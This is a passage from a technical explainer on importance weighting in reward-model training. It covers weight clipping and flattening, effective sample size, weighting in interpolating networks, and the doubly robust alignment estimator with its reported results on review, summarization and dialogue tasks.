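| 10% | 1.8% | 5,100 |
| 15% | 0.01% | 34 |

Real differences are rarely independent, because training shifts a policy towards particular phrases and styles. The loss could therefore be greater than the table suggests.

### Trading noise for bias

Besides clipping weights at a maximum and flattening them, Ackermann and colleagues mention limiting them by dividing the new probability by a blend of the old and new probabilities. With an equal blend, a weight w becomes w / (0.5 + 0.5w), which can't exceed 2.

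All three methods reduce noise by moving the fit back towards the old mix of pairs. In the earlier example, the old policy produced 100 comparisons of A with B and 300 of each of the other pairs, while the new policy needs a ratio of 4.5 to 1. The fit ranks A first only if the weighted ratio is above 3.

| Weights | Weight of an A–B pair | Weight of a pair with D | Weighted ratio | Effective sample size | Ranked first |
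|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 700 | B |
| Equal blend | 1.67 | 0.55 | 1.02 | 534 | B |
| Flattened to the power 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 480 | B |
| Clipped at 2 | 2 | 0.375 | 1.78 | 373 | B |
| Exact | 5.06 | 0.375 | 4.5 | 202 | A |

Only the exact weights give the ranking needed for the new policy, but they reduce the effective sample size from 700 comparisons to about 202. Flattening the weights by raising them to a power would preserve that ranking only if the power were above 0.84. The power of 0.001 used in Ackermann and colleagues' language experiments would leave the ratio at almost exactly 0.33.

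The best compromise between bias and noise depends on the amount of data, because more data reduces only the noise. *PAWS* (2026), which uses human preferences to train agents for control tasks, treats the effective sample size as a setting to tune. Using a smaller effective share of the data let the policy move further from the behavior in that data, which worked better than using a larger share when there were many preferences but worse when there were few.

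Collecting new comparisons avoids the compromise. According to the theory in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), adding more comparisons like the existing ones can reduce the reward model's training error, while adding comparisons of responses closer to the new policy's can improve coverage.

### Whether weights change a large network

Even accurate weights may have little effect on a network that can fit every label. In 2019, Byrd and Lipton's *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* reported that weights influenced large classifiers early in training, but the effect faded as training continued. Penalizing large parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

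The reason lies in the shape of the loss. Suppose a network has fitted two comparisons correctly, with score gaps m₁ and m₂, and the first has 100 times the weight of the second. For large gaps, the logistic loss is close to exp(−m). If the two gaps must add up to some total S, the weighted loss is lowest when

m₁ − m₂ = log 100 ≈ 4.6.

When S is 10, the gaps are about 7.3 and 2.7, so the weight matters a great deal. When S is 1,000, they are about 502.3 and 497.7, and the weight hardly matters. A network that has fitted every label can keep lowering the loss by increasing all the gaps, so the weights gradually lose their influence.

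*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) replied that the problem comes from losses of this shape, not from the size of the network. If the loss is instead 1/m for large gaps, the best gaps have a ratio of √100 = 10 to 1 whatever the total, so they are 9.1 and 0.9 when S is 10, and 909 and 91 when S is 1,000. Penalizing large parameters or stopping early helps in a different way, by keeping S from growing so large.

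Reward models use the logistic loss. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a large network could in principle fit every label, but developers often stop training well before that. Meta trained the *Llama 2* reward models for one pass over the data because longer training led to overfitting. If several raters judge the same pair and disagree, no network can fit all their labels, so the weights still matter.

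Weights can clearly change a reward model, as Wang, Donoway and Murfet's did on RM-Bench. It's less clear that weights based on probability ratios improve one. Ackermann and colleagues saw no gain from stronger weights, and Farquhar and colleagues' weights for active learning didn't help their neural networks.

### Combining weights with a preference model

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) adapt the classical doubly robust estimator to comparisons between responses in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. They estimate the probability that a response from a new policy π is preferred to one from the reference policy that generated the data. They assume that both responses in each recorded pair, y₁ and y₂, come independently from that reference policy.

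The direct estimator fits a preference model g, where g(y, y′) is the predicted chance that y beats y′. It then draws responses from π and averages their predicted chances of beating the recorded responses. The weighted estimator doesn't use a preference model. It averages

½ [w(y₁) · Z + w(y₂) · (1 − Z)]

over the recorded pairs, where Z is 1 if y₁ won and 0 otherwise, and w(y) is the probability of y under π divided by its probability under the reference policy. The combined estimator is the direct one plus a weighted residual, which is the average of

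½ [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] · [Z − g(y₁, y₂)].

Suppose the reference policy writes A, B and D with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, as before, and the new policy always writes B. If identical responses tie, B beats a response from the reference policy with probability

0.2 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 73%.

The table shows what each estimator gives with unlimited data. The correct weight for B is 1/0.2 = 5. The wrong reference policy writes B 40% of the time, which lowers the weight to 1/0.4 = 2.5. The wrong preference model predicts 50% for every pair.

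| Estimator | Reference policy right | Reference policy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 73% | 36.5% |
| Direct, preference model right | 73% | 73% |
| Direct, preference model wrong | 50% | 50% |
| Combined, preference model right | 73% | 73% |
| Combined, preference model wrong | 73% | 61.5% |

The combined estimator is wrong only when both the preference model and the weight are wrong. Its error is then 11.5 points, the product of the preference model's error (23 points) and the weight's relative error (one half).

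Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this. When they choose a policy by maximizing the combined estimate, its shortfall from the best available policy is at most of the order

β + √(v/n) + v/n + (error in the reference policy) × (error in the preference model).

Here β is the strength of the regularization, v measures the complexity of the set of policies, and n is the number of comparisons. If each error is 0.1, their product is 0.01. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the corresponding bound for PPO contains the whole error in the reward model, and the bound for DPO contains the whole error in the reference policy. These are upper limits, so they don't guarantee that the combined method will do better in a particular case.

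Xu and colleagues clip large ratios to stabilize training, but clipping weakens the guarantee. In the example, clipping the weight of 5 to 2.5 has the same effect as using the wrong reference policy. If the preference model is also wrong, the combined estimate falls to 61.5%, even though the developer knows the reference policy exactly.

### Tests on reviews, summaries and dialogue

Xu and colleagues first tested the estimator on film reviews from IMDb. They trained a language model to write reviews and had an automatic classifier pick the more positive review in each pair. They then trained a second model with DPO and calculated, from a large number of samples, that it beat the first with probability 0.681.

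The researchers compared four versions of the combined estimator across 500 simulations, with the preference model and the reference policy each either right or wrong. They used random numbers between 0 and 1 as the wrong preference model, and the language model before its training on reviews as the wrong reference policy. With both wrong, the mean squared error barely improved beyond 800 comparisons. Getting either one right reduced the error substantially, and with both right it was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons. This agrees with the theory, but the researchers had the correct models, which developers normally don't.

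They also trained policies with the combined method, using GPT-4o as the judge. On the TL;DR summarization task, the available reference model had learned from only a filtered part of the data, so its probabilities were probably wrong. The combined method beat PPO, DPO and all seven DPO variants they tried. The table shows its win rates against the variants when it used a Bradley-Terry preference model.

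| Opponent on TL;DR | Win rate of the combined method |
|---|---|
| ORPO | 57.5% |
| cDPO | 63.5% |
| rDPO | 65.0% |
| RSO | 69.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% |
| CPO | 90.0% |
| IPO | 98.5% |

The results on Anthropic's HH data were closer. With a Bradley-Terry preference model, the method beat PPO 57% of the time and did about as well as DPO. It did better with a more general preference model that doesn't give each response a single score. On instructions from outside the dataset, this version roughly matched the three DPO variants designed for noisy labels (cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO) and beat the other variants. The comparisons test whole training methods, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the weights.

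### What the combination assumes

Many preference datasets violate the assumption that both responses come independently from one reference policy. In HelpSteer3-Preference, two different models wrote the responses in each pair. If a strong model's answers usually face a weak model's answers, the weighted estimator would treat the easy wins as evidence about the whole pool, even if the developer knew exactly how common each response was. The combined estimator would then depend on the preference model being correct.

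The method also doesn't correct for confounding by the rater, because its preference function is the probability that y₁ beats y₂ given only the prompt, not who is choosing. In the egg-poaching example, an assistant with memory left a group of raters among whom the short answer won 30% of the time, although it would have won 50% among all users. A preference model that predicts 30% has no average error on the recorded comparisons, so the weighted residual averages zero and doesn't correct the estimate.

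The target also depends on the comparison distribution. In the example with A, B and D, a policy that always writes B beats the reference policy 73% of the time, while one that always writes A beats it 57% of the time. Without regularization, the method would choose B, even though 55% of people prefer A to B. If the reference policy wrote D less often, the same people's preferences could lead the method to choose A.
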